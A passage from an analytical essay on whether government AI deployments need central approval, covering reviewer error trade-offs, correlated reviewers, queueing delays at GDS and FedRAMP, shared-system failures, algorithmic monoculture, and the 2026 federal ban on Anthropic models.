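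A department that knows a central team will check its work may therefore lower its own standard, even if its staff are diligent. The government would then get fewer false refusals than the simple formula predicts, but also less of the extra safety the second review was meant to add.

### A test on mutual funds

The model is hard to test because organisations rarely record what they turned down or how it would have gone. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied American mutual funds, which disclose their holdings every quarter. He could therefore see which shares each fund had bought, which it had passed over and how both then performed. He took the funds' decision-making structure from descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. The sample covered 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy.

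The results matched the predictions. Funds whose managers could each buy independently bought 30% to 50% more shares than funds whose managers had to agree. They missed fewer good shares but bought more bad ones. Funds with a single manager fell in between, although their difference from the funds that required agreement was too small to be statistically reliable.

The total of the two errors was about the same for every structure. A missed gain and an equal loss cost a fund the same, so changing the structure swapped one mistake for another without making the fund better at choosing. A government could expect to benefit from such a change only because one of its mistakes may be much worse than the other. Csaszar recommends unanimity where a bad approval is the worse error and independent approval where a missed opportunity is.

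The effects were small. Structure and the other variables together explained less than 3% of the variation in either kind of error, though few choices an organisation makes have outcomes as unpredictable as share prices. Only 52 of the funds let managers act independently, and Csaszar assumed that joint managers had to agree when a fund's description did not say how they worked. A fund also finds out within months how its choice performed, whereas a department may run a harmful system for years without knowing. The study is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in government.

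### When the second reviewer relies on the first

The formula p² holds only if the reviewers judge independently. Suppose the second reviewer in the example copies the first one's verdict half the time. Two vetoes then let through 64.8 good systems and 1.2 harmful ones. The second reviewer stops 0.8 harmful systems instead of 1.6, while the department waits just as long for an answer. A second reviewer who always copied the first would stop none and only add delay.

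The result is worse when both reviewers miss the same harmful systems but disagree about good ones. If the department's paperwork leaves out the fact that makes a system dangerous, a central team that reads only the paperwork will miss it too, as Australia's Expenditure Review Committee did with Robodebt. The same team can still reject a good system for its own reasons. In the extreme case, the second review stops neither of the two harmful systems that the first reviewer missed, and the government still loses 14.4 good ones.

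Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended the model to allow for this difference between good and bad cases. They proved that a panel that must be unanimous to approve makes more false approvals as its members' errors on bad cases become more alike, and that a panel whose errors are almost identical performs like one reviewer. They then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models judging material such as factual claims and computer code. Asking the same model again produced almost a copy of its first answer. Errors were still correlated between freely downloadable models from different families, at about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A department and a central team that both used AI to read impact assessments would therefore gain some protection from using different models, but less than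 they might expect.

Human reviewers with the same training could have a similar problem. Arbuzov calculates that when twelve evaluators' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Adding people also makes the average steadier, so the panel becomes more confident without becoming much less biased.

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a dose of medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, found that even where nurses made more than 90% of the required checks, only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's answer influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that staff met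 a two-signature rule with checks that were "performative at best". Such a rule can be hard to remove even when people doubt that it works. One nurse recalled that managers had immediately refused an offer to drop it for oral medicines.

### When each expects the other to catch it

Reviewers may also put in less effort because someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this by asking volunteers to search images resembling breast X-rays for a hidden letter. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

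When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, nobody put in less effort. The pairs found 71% of the targets, against 40% for people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms, the trade-off Sah and Stiglitz described. In another experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but this was not significantly less time than people working alone spent. When the partner's marks stopped appearing, the second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and the pairs still did much better than individuals.

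These results count against the strongest version of the worry, but loafing can be more serious. Cymek cites an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant where pairs together checked no more than one person did alone. The participants in that experiment had several tasks at once, while the volunteers searching the images had only one. A central team working through a long queue is probably more like the chemical plant participants.

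Research on guards at nuclear sites points to a third danger. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make a site less secure, because guards can fail for the same reason, leave the work to one another, or make managers confident enough to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of these three reasons. A government department might take more risks in the same way, proposing a more dangerous use of AI because it trusts the centre to stop anything really bad.

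### The "double tick"

British officials called duplicated review a "double tick". Specialists inside a department approved spending, and then specialists in the same field at the centre approved it again, according to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025). The central controls dated from a time when departments had few such specialists. As departments hired more of them, the second approval increasingly came from someone with the same training reading the same case.

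The report says GDS received about 2,400 digital cases between January and October 2025, and 79% were approved without conditions. We should expect a high approval rate when the first reviewer is reasonably good. Even the fully independent second reviewer in the example approves 58 of the 74 proposals that arrive, or 78%. There is stronger evidence of automatic approval in the figures for expensive temporary staff. The Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests it received in 2024 and did nothing except sometimes ask for more information. A control like that can save money only by discouraging departments from making requests.

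The report's most striking example is High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway project. Decisions passed through the company building the line, the Department for Transport, a review by a central projects body, and then the Cabinet Office and Treasury, often one after another. The process could take up to nine months and lead to "few material changes", and the Office for Value for Money says it "failed to prevent poor outcomes".

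If those five bodies had been independent reviewers like the ones in the example, each with a veto, they would have approved only a third of good proposals and about one in three thousand harmful ones. The real process evidently worked differently. The later reviewers may have relied on the earlier ones, or ministers may have been so committed to the railway that refusal was not a serious option. Either way, more layers would not have helped. HS2's revised costs and schedule are now due to go through a single joint assurance process instead, lasting about three months.

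The Office for Value for Money also argues that overlapping approvals dilute accountability. If a department and the centre both approve a project that fails, the accounting officer can point to the central approval, and the central team can say it relied on what the department provided. Parliament then struggles to establish who made the final decision. Sah and Stiglitz mention a similar criticism of modern bureaucracies, that collective decisions make it hard to reward or punish individual officials.

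For this to affect safety, unclear blame must also make people less careful. *Lean back or lean in?*, a study of people working with robots, offers some support for that. It predicts loafing when nobody can trace a result to a particular member of the team. But people can also work harder when they know a colleague will see what they did. The first inspectors in Cymek's second experiment took slightly longer than people working alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Clear responsibility also does little if, as Maude complained, permanent secretaries rarely suffer for bad decisions.

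The report argues for a reform that the Treasury wanted, and its examples were chosen to support that argument. It does not count the bad projects that a second approval stopped or improved. GDS's savings estimates, though rough, suggest there were some.

### Severe and irreversible harm

People who favour a second review can accept nearly all of this and still want one where a mistake would be terrible, because a large enough harm outweighs the loss from blocking any number of useful summarising tools. Their case is stronger when the harm is hard to reverse. A department can resubmit a proposal that a reviewer wrongly refused, but it can't easily give someone back a home they lost after a wrongly approved system stopped their payments.

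False refusals also do harm, but it is easier to miss. If a reviewer blocks a good letter-sorting tool for a year, some urgent letters will sit unread. The people who wrote them will never know that a tool could have helped, so they can't complain to Parliament about it. A reviewer who hears only about false approvals will tend to become too strict.

Even for dangerous systems, improving the first reviewer may be better than adding a second with a veto. A single reviewer who approved 90% of good proposals and 10% of harmful ones would let through 81 good systems and one harmful one. Two ordinary reviewers with vetoes would do better only if a harmful system did more than 39 times as much harm as a good system did good. This strongly supports the Office for Value for Money's principle that approval should be "done once and done well", provided that training or hiring can produce such a reviewer.

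Another option is to bring in a third reviewer when the first two disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their model to committees, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that arrangements between the two extremes can achieve better trade-offs but require consulting more people. In the example, an independent tie-breaker would let through 80.6 good systems and about one harmful one, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. It would take 232 reviews per hundred proposals, compared with 174 under two vetoes. Two vetoes are better only when the harm is more than 36 times the benefit, so the invented benefits system, at 25 times, would do better with a tie-breaker.

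Above that ratio, there is a good case for a second veto if the second reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. For a benefits system, the central reviewer would finish testing the system on old case files before seeing the department's conclusion.

Since April 2026, a benefits-eligibility system would not need a second approval, however much harm it could do, if it cost less than the department's delegated authority limit and officials considered it routine.

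## When central approval becomes a bottleneck

A second approval takes time even when both reviewers agree. If a central team takes six months to approve a good letter-sorting tool, the department goes without it for those six months, just as it would if the team had refused it.

Some delay is worth having. Suppose a central reviewer asks how a tool handles letters in poor English, and the department tests it on a thousand old letters, finds a fault and fixes it. That might take six weeks, but it improves the tool. In a bottleneck, central reviewers receive more proposals than they can handle, so each proposal spends most of its time waiting for someone to look at it. Hiring another reviewer would shorten that wait, but it would not speed up the department's test. Officials can check which kind of delay they have by comparing the proposal a department submitted with the one it got back.

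### How a queue builds up

The simplest model of a queue gives this formula:

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of cases a team can finish in a week if it always has work. Arrivals are the average number of new cases each week. The answer is in weeks and includes both the wait and the review.

If a team can handle 10 cases a week and 8 arrive each week, the average case takes half a week. At 9 arrivals it takes one week, at 9.5 it takes two, and at 9.9 it takes ten. An increase of less than a quarter in the number of cases therefore makes the average case take twenty times as long. If 10 or more arrive each week, the queue keeps growing.

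Queues form even when a review team has enough capacity for its average workload, because cases arrive unevenly. Reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one. After a busy week, a team with plenty of spare capacity soon catches up, but a team with almost none may take months.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that the team handles them one at a time. If cases arrived at regular intervals and all took equally long, there would be no queue until the team reached full capacity. Government work is unlikely to be that orderly, so the steep rise in waiting times near full capacity is realistic, though the exact figures are only a guide.

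This makes it easy to damage a central team while trying to save money. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of the week may decide the team is too big. But with 8 cases arriving, cutting capacity from 10 to 9 doubles the average time a case takes.

Growth in demand can also make central approval a bottleneck. If a central team that could handle 10 cases a week had a year to review the 445 high-impact uses on the US inventory, about 8.6 cases would arrive each week and the average case would take about 0.7 weeks. If the number of uses then rose by 17%, the team would never catch up. The total number of AI uses on the federal inventory rose by much more than 17% in 2025.

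### One queue or ten

Queueing theory also provides one of the better arguments for centralising. Ten departments might each have one reviewer, who finishes one case a week on average. The same ten people could instead work in a central team, where whoever is free takes the next case. The table shows the average time from submission to decision, calculated with the Erlang C formula, the standard formula for several reviewers who share a queue.

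| Reviewers' workload | Ten separate queues | One shared queue | One shared queue, if each review takes 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 weeks | 1.1 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 80% | 5 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 90% | 10 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When reviewers are busy 90% of the time, a case that takes one week to review waits nine weeks in a separate departmental queue, but about two-thirds of a week in a shared one. Sharing the queue prevents one department's reviewer from having a dozen cases waiting while another's has nothing to do. Replacing a central team with ten small ones to avoid queues may therefore make the queues longer.

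The advantage depends on every reviewer handling every case equally quickly. In the last column, the central reviewers need 10% longer because they must learn how each department works. This hardly matters at the two lower workloads, but at 90% it takes the team to 99% of its capacity and eliminates the advantage. At that workload, the team could not keep up if reviews took more than about 11% longer.

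Pooling also fails when only certain reviewers can handle a case. If only two of the ten reviewers understand benefits law, every benefits case must wait for one of them, even when the other eight are free. The gain from pooling should therefore be largest for work that is much the same everywhere, such as checking a model's security, and smallest for judging whether a tool treats benefit claimants fairly.

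Ten departments could agree to share reviewers without giving anyone a veto over their decisions, and their cases would move just as quickly.

### Where GDS's time went

The National Audit Office's 2017 audit of GDS, *Digital transformation in government*, has the best figures on how a central team in the UK spent its time. Eight people reviewed about 500 spending requests a year. The auditors compared the time the team spent on requests of different sizes with the resulting savings.

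| Size of request | Share of the team's time | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Less than £1 million | 47% | 1% |
| £1 million to £5 million | 23% | 2% |
| £5 million to £50 million | 26% | 29% |
| £50 million or more | 4% | 67% |

The time figures cover April 2014 to October 2016, but the savings figures cover only 2015–16. GDS claimed £339 million of savings that year, and the equivalent of nearly four full-time reviewers worked on requests that produced about 1% of it, or £3.4 million. (The earlier figure of £13 million over five years assumes the same share in every year.) The largest contracts took about a third of one person's time and produced two-thirds of the savings.

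Nobody has published how busy the team was, but if it was busy 95% of the time, dropping the small requests would have cut that to about 50%. According to the queue formula, a case needing an average amount of work would then have taken about a tenth as long. The larger cases that remained would have needed more work than average, so the real gain would have been smaller.

GDS may not have been the slowest part of the process. The National Audit Office found that GDS generally met its targets for assessing applications, but that the overall process could still be long because departments needed other approvals too. Departments also came to GDS late. In 2016–17, GDS had not previously seen 40% of the projects that reached it with a full business case. By that stage a department has usually chosen its solution, and a reviewer who finds a basic flaw can do little except refuse or ask for small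 changes. Late review is therefore likely to cause delay with little benefit.

GDS received about 2,400 cases between January and October 2025, or 12 every working day, according to the Office for Value for Money. That is nearly six times the earlier annual rate, although the two counts may define a case differently. GDS coped by leaving the safer cases to departments' own assurers, and it approved 757 in a day or less.

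The queue at GDS was evidently not the problem for those 757 cases, nearly a third of the total. The report gives no times for the other 1,600 or so. Even an average would not have helped much, because an average of about three months could come from one approval that took a day and another that took six months.

Central approval takes up staff time as well as delaying projects, because departmental staff have to fill in the forms and attend the meetings. The Department for Work and Pensions switched to the lighter pipeline system in 2017, and its digital director, Tamara Bruck, said the change had "given thousands of hours back to colleagues", according to the Government Digital Service's *How GDS is saving money and thousands of hours* (2018). GDS was promoting its own reform and did not explain how the hours were counted, but the claim is believable because the department runs the largest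 IT estate in UK government.

### Forty approval points

HMRC, the tax authority, was modernising its computer systems through eight linked programmes. The Office for Value for Money found that together they went through up to 40 approval and assurance points because the centre of government reviewed each programme separately. Three ministers from other departments had to agree, as well as HMRC's own minister. On one programme, HMRC finished negotiating with the supplier and then had to wait at least two months before it could award the contract.

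Forty approval points across eight programmes is an average of five each. If five approvals follow one another and each takes two weeks, a programme waits ten weeks, even though no single team has been slow. The risk of delay also grows with each approval. If each approval independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, a programme with five has a 59% chance of getting them all on time. For eight programmes that depend on one another, the chance that all 40 arrive on time is about 1.5%.

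Under the reformed system, HMRC would face two approval points instead of 40, and could negotiate with suppliers while the centre considered the business case. Negotiating during the review would save at least two months without requiring faster reviews. Delays cost money because the department has to keep the old system running and suppliers charge more when they expect a slow decision.

In 2023–24 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government could spend only £10 million from its day-to-day budget without asking the Treasury, so 94% of its activity needed Treasury approval, which often added six weeks or more. By November 2025 the limit for its communities spending had risen to £80 million. The Office for Value for Money found "no evidence for value added by the additional control", which is weaker than evidence that the control added no value. It also reports that the Treasury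 officials who dealt with the ministry had less time for its large and complicated programmes. A low limit can therefore weaken review of the programmes where the centre has most to offer.

GDS played no part in the housing ministry's delay, so removing GDS's veto would not have shortened it. An AI approval that went through the Treasury could take just as long.

### What a high approval rate proves

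Critics of central approval often point out that it rarely leads to a refusal. They ask why approval was required if GDS approved 79% of cases without conditions, many of them within a day.

The criticism overlooks the effect that central approval can have before a proposal is submitted. A department that expects questions about value for money may improve a weak proposal or drop it. The team building the letter-sorting tool might test it more carefully because it knows that someone outside the team will read the results. The central team would then receive better proposals and approve them quickly, and its high approval rate could wrongly suggest that its review was unnecessary.

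This reply is plausible but needs evidence, because a defender of the control could use it for any approval rate, including 100%. It also fits some cases much better than others. About 500 of the 2,400 cases did not receive unconditional approval from GDS, and the report does not break them down into refusals, conditional approvals and open cases. If GDS improved even half of those, the control had some effect. The argument for making departments wait is weakest for the 757 cases that GDS approved within a day, since a reviewer can't have learned much in that time.

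Better data could settle most of this:

- GDS could take a sample of cases and compare the first draft with the approved version. Departments' own records would show which proposals they abandoned and why.
- Researchers could compare projects that cost just under £1 million, the old threshold for most technology, with projects just over it. These should be alike except for the control. If the ones above the line failed less often, the control probably helped.
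- A suspicious number of projects priced at £990,000 would mean that departments were trimming or splitting them to avoid the control.
- The end of the controls in April 2026 will eventually allow a comparison over time, though the Treasury changed other rules on the same day.

Even if the prospect of central review does deter poorly prepared projects, not every project needs to wait for approval. A central team could let small projects start at once and then examine one in ten, chosen at random. Departments would still have a reason to prepare properly, provided that failing the check had consequences, and the other nine projects would lose no time. Random checks after launch suit a meeting summariser better than a system that can stop someone's benefits, because a mistake in the benefits system could lead to an eviction before anyone checks it.

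### FedRAMP: a queue of nearly two years

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, meaning software that runs on a supplier's computers, before US agencies use them. The Obama administration created it in 2011 so that agencies would not have to repeat one another's reviews. It matters for AI because agencies get most of their AI models as cloud services.

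FedRAMP never fully controlled which products agencies could use. A supplier could go to a central board or find an agency to sponsor its product, and the sponsoring agency could start using the product while FedRAMP finished its review. But other agencies treated FedRAMP's approval as the government's seal of quality, so suppliers without it had trouble selling widely.

The central route was the Joint Authorization Board, with members from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and GSA. It had so little capacity that it aimed to take on only 12 suppliers a year, according to FedRAMP's 2020 guide, *Get Authorized*. Its only compulsory test for selecting them was demand from a wide variety of agencies. This is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but it favours products that officials already know. After the board approved a product, an agency still had to issue its own authorisation.

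The board then stopped work for nearly a year while the government redesigned the programme. This paused reviews for suppliers that the board had already selected, and FedRAMP (2024) told them to look for an interested agency or hope for one of a limited number of reviews by its own staff.

By late 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting for final review, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 in the next financial year, according to FedRAMP (2025). At that rate, a service joining the queue would wait about 1.8 years. This is consistent with suppliers' actual waits for final authorisation, which were more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new supplier that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Changes to approved products had a separate queue, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, complained in 2023 that significant changes took 4 to 12 months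 to approve.

### What the redesign changed

In July 2024 OMB replaced the policy behind FedRAMP. The new board that took over sets requirements and oversees the programme but takes no part in individual approvals, according to GovConWire's *OMB establishes FedRAMP Board*. In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new process in which suppliers demonstrate their security through measured results that software can read instead of long written descriptions.

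FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in the 2025 financial year, up from 49 the year before, according to its timeline, and cleared its backlog. GSA estimated that an authorisation now took about five weeks instead of more than a year, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). Both times cover only FedRAMP's own review, not the months a supplier spends preparing for it.

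Of the 144 authorisations, 131 went through the old process, so most of the improvement that officials credited to 20x must have come from two other decisions that FedRAMP describes. It added review capacity by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board also made each review a smaller job by telling reviewers to make sure that agencies had the information to judge a risk, instead of trying to remove every risk themselves. Whether this second change was an improvement depends on what the agencies then did with the information.

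ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, raised doubts about FedRAMP's checks in March 2026. It reported that the programme had a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and about two dozen employees, and that former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp for industry. GSA replied that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to do that, so they depend on assessors whom the suppliers choose and pay. However, FedRAMP initially approved only 12 of 26 submissions in the first 20x pilot and 8 of 14 in the second. Some of the others passed later, so these figures are only modest evidence that the new process involves real checking.

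The old, slow process did not guarantee careful decisions either. ProPublica found that FedRAMP began reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, in April 2020 and approved it in December 2024. Reviewers had asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data, and never received what they wanted. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that there was no standard for the diagrams. By October 2023, three and a half years into the review, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on it, or 12 weeks' work for one person. More reviewers would have made little difference, because most of the time went on waiting for documents and arguing about them.

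Meanwhile, agencies kept adopting the product. A new team reviewed it in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but refusing approval would have disrupted every agency that already used it. FedRAMP approved it with conditions and a warning. A refusal in the first six months would have disrupted few agencies. A slow review can therefore be weaker than a quick one when agencies keep using the product in the meantime. The same could happen with an AI assistant that staff adopt while a central team is still considering it.

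### AI models change faster than approvals

More than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x, the new version of FedRAMP, and the first full certification under it, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full certification at the middle level of security around the end of October 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a pilot certification at that level. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, are at the beginning of the process. The old backlog was about the same size, but its products were stuck at the end of the process.

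Newer AI models can come out during a seventeen-month wait for FedRAMP approval. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and two newer Sonnet models by the end of May 2025. A product built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that joined the FedRAMP queue on the model's release day could still have been waiting when the second of those newer models came out.

Even short approvals can cause problems if every new version of a model needs one. Suppose a supplier replaces its model every six months. A five-week approval takes up about a fifth of the time before the next version arrives, and a ten-week series of approvals takes up nearly two-fifths. If approval takes a year, the department never has the current model. That may not matter much for sorting letters if the old model does the job well. It is more serious if the new version fixes a security flaw, or if the supplier withdraws the old one before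 the department has permission to use its replacement.

FedRAMP has responded to the bottleneck by no longer approving most changes in advance. Since February 2026, according to FedRAMP, suppliers have been able to notify agencies of a significant change instead of requesting approval. This removes the queue for changes, but each agency must work out whether a change matters. For example, an agency notified of a model upgrade would still have to find out whether the new version ranks letters about eviction lower than the old one did.

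Before a new version of an AI tool that ranks letters goes live, a department could test it on a few hundred old letters that experienced caseworkers have already ranked. A central team could approve that test once instead of approving every version. The test might take an afternoon, so the department would have little reason to skip it, but someone there would have to read the supplier's notices and add new letters as the problems people write about change.

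## Whether one central team becomes a single point of failure

If a central team approves one test of a letter-sorting tool for every department to use, any gap in the test affects every department. Critics of central gatekeeping often call such a team a single point of failure. The phrase covers at least five kinds of failure, and central review causes only some of them.

| Failure | Example | Cause |
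|---|---|---|
| Copied mistake | The team approves a harmful product and every department uses it | Central review, if departments stop checking for themselves |
| Outage | A shared platform breaks down and stops every service on it | Shared systems |
| Dependence on one supplier or one order | A supplier withdraws its model, or a leader bans it everywhere | Shared systems and the chain of command |
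| Capture or misuse | People with an interest in the outcome take control of the team | Central review, especially if the team also buys or runs systems |
| Loss of the team | A reorganisation scatters the reviewers | Central review, especially if departments must wait for its approval |

Shared systems are products, platforms and suppliers that many departments use. A government can have them without any central review. US agencies approve their own AI, for example, but many of them use the same few models. Abolishing a central review team would not protect departments from a fire in a shared data centre.

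When a central team wrongly approves a product, the mistake does its full damage only if departments rely on the approval instead of running their own checks. If each department still tests the product properly, most will find the fault. But under gatekeeping, a wrong refusal blocks every department at once, however good their own reviewers are.

### Twenty departments and one flawed product

Suppose 20 departments want the same product, which has a serious flaw. Each department reviews it independently and has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. On average, four departments miss it and start using the product. The chance that at least one department misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 95 trillion.

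Now suppose a central team reviews the product for all 20 departments. It has better testers and misses the flaw only 5% of the time, so the average number of affected departments falls from four to one. But the flaw now affects no departments in 95 cases out of 100 and all 20 in the other five. Those five are common-mode failures, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause.

If each affected department adds the same amount of harm, expected harm under central review is a quarter of that under separate review. This advantage shrinks or reverses if harm grows faster than the number of departments affected. If harm grows with the square of that number, so that two failures are four times as bad as one, expected harm is 19.2 under separate review and 20 under central review. If it grows with the cube, expected harm is nearly four times as high under central review as under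 separate review.

Harm grows faster than the number of failures when departments would otherwise help one another. If a payment system fails in one department, others can lend staff and the supplier's engineers can concentrate on fixing it. If it fails in all 20, no department has staff to spare and the engineers have 20 urgent customers. Suppose a government can cope as long as fewer than ten departments fail together. Ten or more fail about 0.26% of the time under separate review and 5% of the time under central review, nearly 20 times as often.

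For a meeting summariser, 20 failures are probably only 20 times as annoying as one, so the average number of failures is the right measure. A rare total failure deserves more weight when the software pays benefits or controls staff access to other systems.

Separate review also lets departments warn each other, an advantage the averages don't show. If 16 departments find the flaw, any of them can warn the other four, whereas if a central team misses it, no other department has reviewed the product. Separate reviews could therefore do better than either arrangement above if departments share results quickly and somebody knows which other departments use the product.

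### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The calculation for separate review assumes that departments make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same model, because they will read the same supplier's documents and may run the same published tests. If they use AI to help with the review, its mistakes may overlap too, since Li and Hai found correlated errors even between different families of models.

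Suppose 10% of flaws are so well hidden that every department misses them, and each department independently misses about 11% of the rest. Each department still misses about 20% of flaws overall, so an average of four departments still miss any given flaw. But all 20 now miss the same flaw about 10% of the time, twice as often as under the central team. In this case, the central team leads to fewer failures on average and makes it less likely that every department fails at once.

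A central team might also miss the well-hidden flaws. If that raised its overall miss rate to 10%, total failure would be equally likely under both arrangements, and the average number of departments affected would be two under central review and four under separate review. The central team's advantage comes entirely from being better at finding flaws. If it missed 20% of them, as a department does, the average would be four under both arrangements. The government would then face a 20% chance of total failure, and the only benefit of central review would be less duplicated work.

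The argument against a central reviewer is strongest when departments use different products and their reviewers look for different things. If 20 departments rely on one model and one supplier's assurances, they share a point of failure with or without a central team.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease. They modelled employers choosing from the same pool of applicants and proved that employers can make worse choices as a group when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's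 own judgement.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two departments each hire one analyst from the same shortlist of three people, two good and one bad. Each department's own panel ranks the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. A ranking program is slightly more accurate, at 8%, 28% and 64%.

If both departments use the program, they hire the top two names on its list. Both hires are good only when the program ranks the bad candidate last, which happens 64% of the time.

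If they use separate panels, the first department hires a good candidate 90% of the time. The second panel then chooses between the remaining good candidate and the bad one. It chooses correctly in the 60% of cases where it ranked the bad candidate last and in half of the 30% where it ranked the bad candidate second, so it is right 75% of the time. The chance that both hires are good is 90% of 75%, or 67.5%. The less accurate panels do better together because the second one judges the candidates afresh.

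Departments rarely compete for the same claimant the way employers compete for applicants, so this result only partly applies to government. It applies more closely to people who depend on several departments at once. Suppose people with poor English write to the benefits, tax and housing offices, and each office's software misreads 20% of their letters. If the mistakes are independent, all three offices will misread letters from 0.8% of these people. If the offices share a model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, the figure rises to 20%.

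*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested for this pattern by comparing how often every system failed the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model varied with how developers had adapted the model to each task. Two departments that adapt the same model differently may therefore get some protection, but assuming so without testing would be unwise.

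It is unclear how large the losses from monoculture are in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) set an upper bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". It left open how large the loss could be in other models.

### The Daejeon fire

The clearest recent example of an outage in a shared government system is from South Korea. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving batteries out of a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which hosts computer systems for departments across the government. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and the centre shut down hundreds of others. People lost access to the government's main website for public services, to mobile identity cards and to post office banking.

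The interior ministry first counted 647 systems out of action. The centre had also lost the software that kept track of its systems. About two weeks later, after recovering that software, the ministry corrected the number to 709. By then only about 30% of the systems were working again. Most of the rest returned by mid-November, and the last ones around the end of the year.

The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, a shared drive where officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building, which officials said was because of its size. Korea JoongAng Daily's *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available* (2025) reported that the Ministry of Personnel Management was badly affected because all its staff used G-Drive. The Office for Government Policy Coordination, which used the drive less, lost less data.

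The fire is strong evidence about shared hosting, but it has no bearing on central review. If it had destroyed the office of a team that approved other departments' software, that software would have kept running. The fire is also weak evidence for giving every department its own server room, because small server rooms catch fire too, and a department with little money may have worse backups than the centre. A second site that could take over quickly would have prevented most of the disruption, and a copy stored elsewhere would have saved the files.

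A shared AI platform has the same weakness. A department that uses one to sort its letters needs a fallback for when the platform stops working, even if it is only to have caseworkers open the post in the order it arrived.

### One order to every agency

On 27 February 2026, President Trump announced on social media that he was banning US agencies from using Anthropic's AI. In a dispute with the Pentagon, the company had refused to drop its usage policy's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. The ban took effect immediately for most agencies, but agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department, had six months to phase out the company's technology.

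The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records how fast agencies obeyed. GSA, the Office of Personnel Management and the housing finance regulator acted the same day. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use a Claude model. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use, and Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's AI.

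Each major agency had its own chief AI officer, governance board and approvals, so the system was already decentralised. Decentralisation did not protect the agencies, because they all answer to the same president. A government that leaves AI approvals to departments may remove the central reviewer as a point of failure while its leader remains one.

The order also did not depend on a technical review. The government's whole justification in court was a four-page Pentagon memo, written after the president and the defence secretary had made their announcements. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

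### What the order cost

The negative effects varied a lot between agencies. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* gives several examples, and Defense One (2026) describes what happened to the State Department's chatbot.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools |
| State | StateChat, an assistant used by thousands of staff | Switched to an OpenAI model whose training data ended 13 months earlier |
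| NASA | Two chatbots, one a pilot and one planned | No clear alternative model |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for drafting and summaries | Stopped, with no expected effect on its work |

The State Department had built StateChat to work with several models, and a person who knew the system told FedScoop that the order showed this was the right approach. The department still had to accept older information, at least for a time.

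The shutdown disrupted the Department of Health and Human Services most. The department had given Claude to all its staff in December, and its AI leaders heard of the shutdown less than an hour after the president's post. According to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026), thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. An anonymous leader at the department said people lost work and called it "a waste of government resources". FedScoop reported that the email announcing the shutdown said the department would preserve users' history, so some staff may have lost only access to their work. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available at the department throughout.

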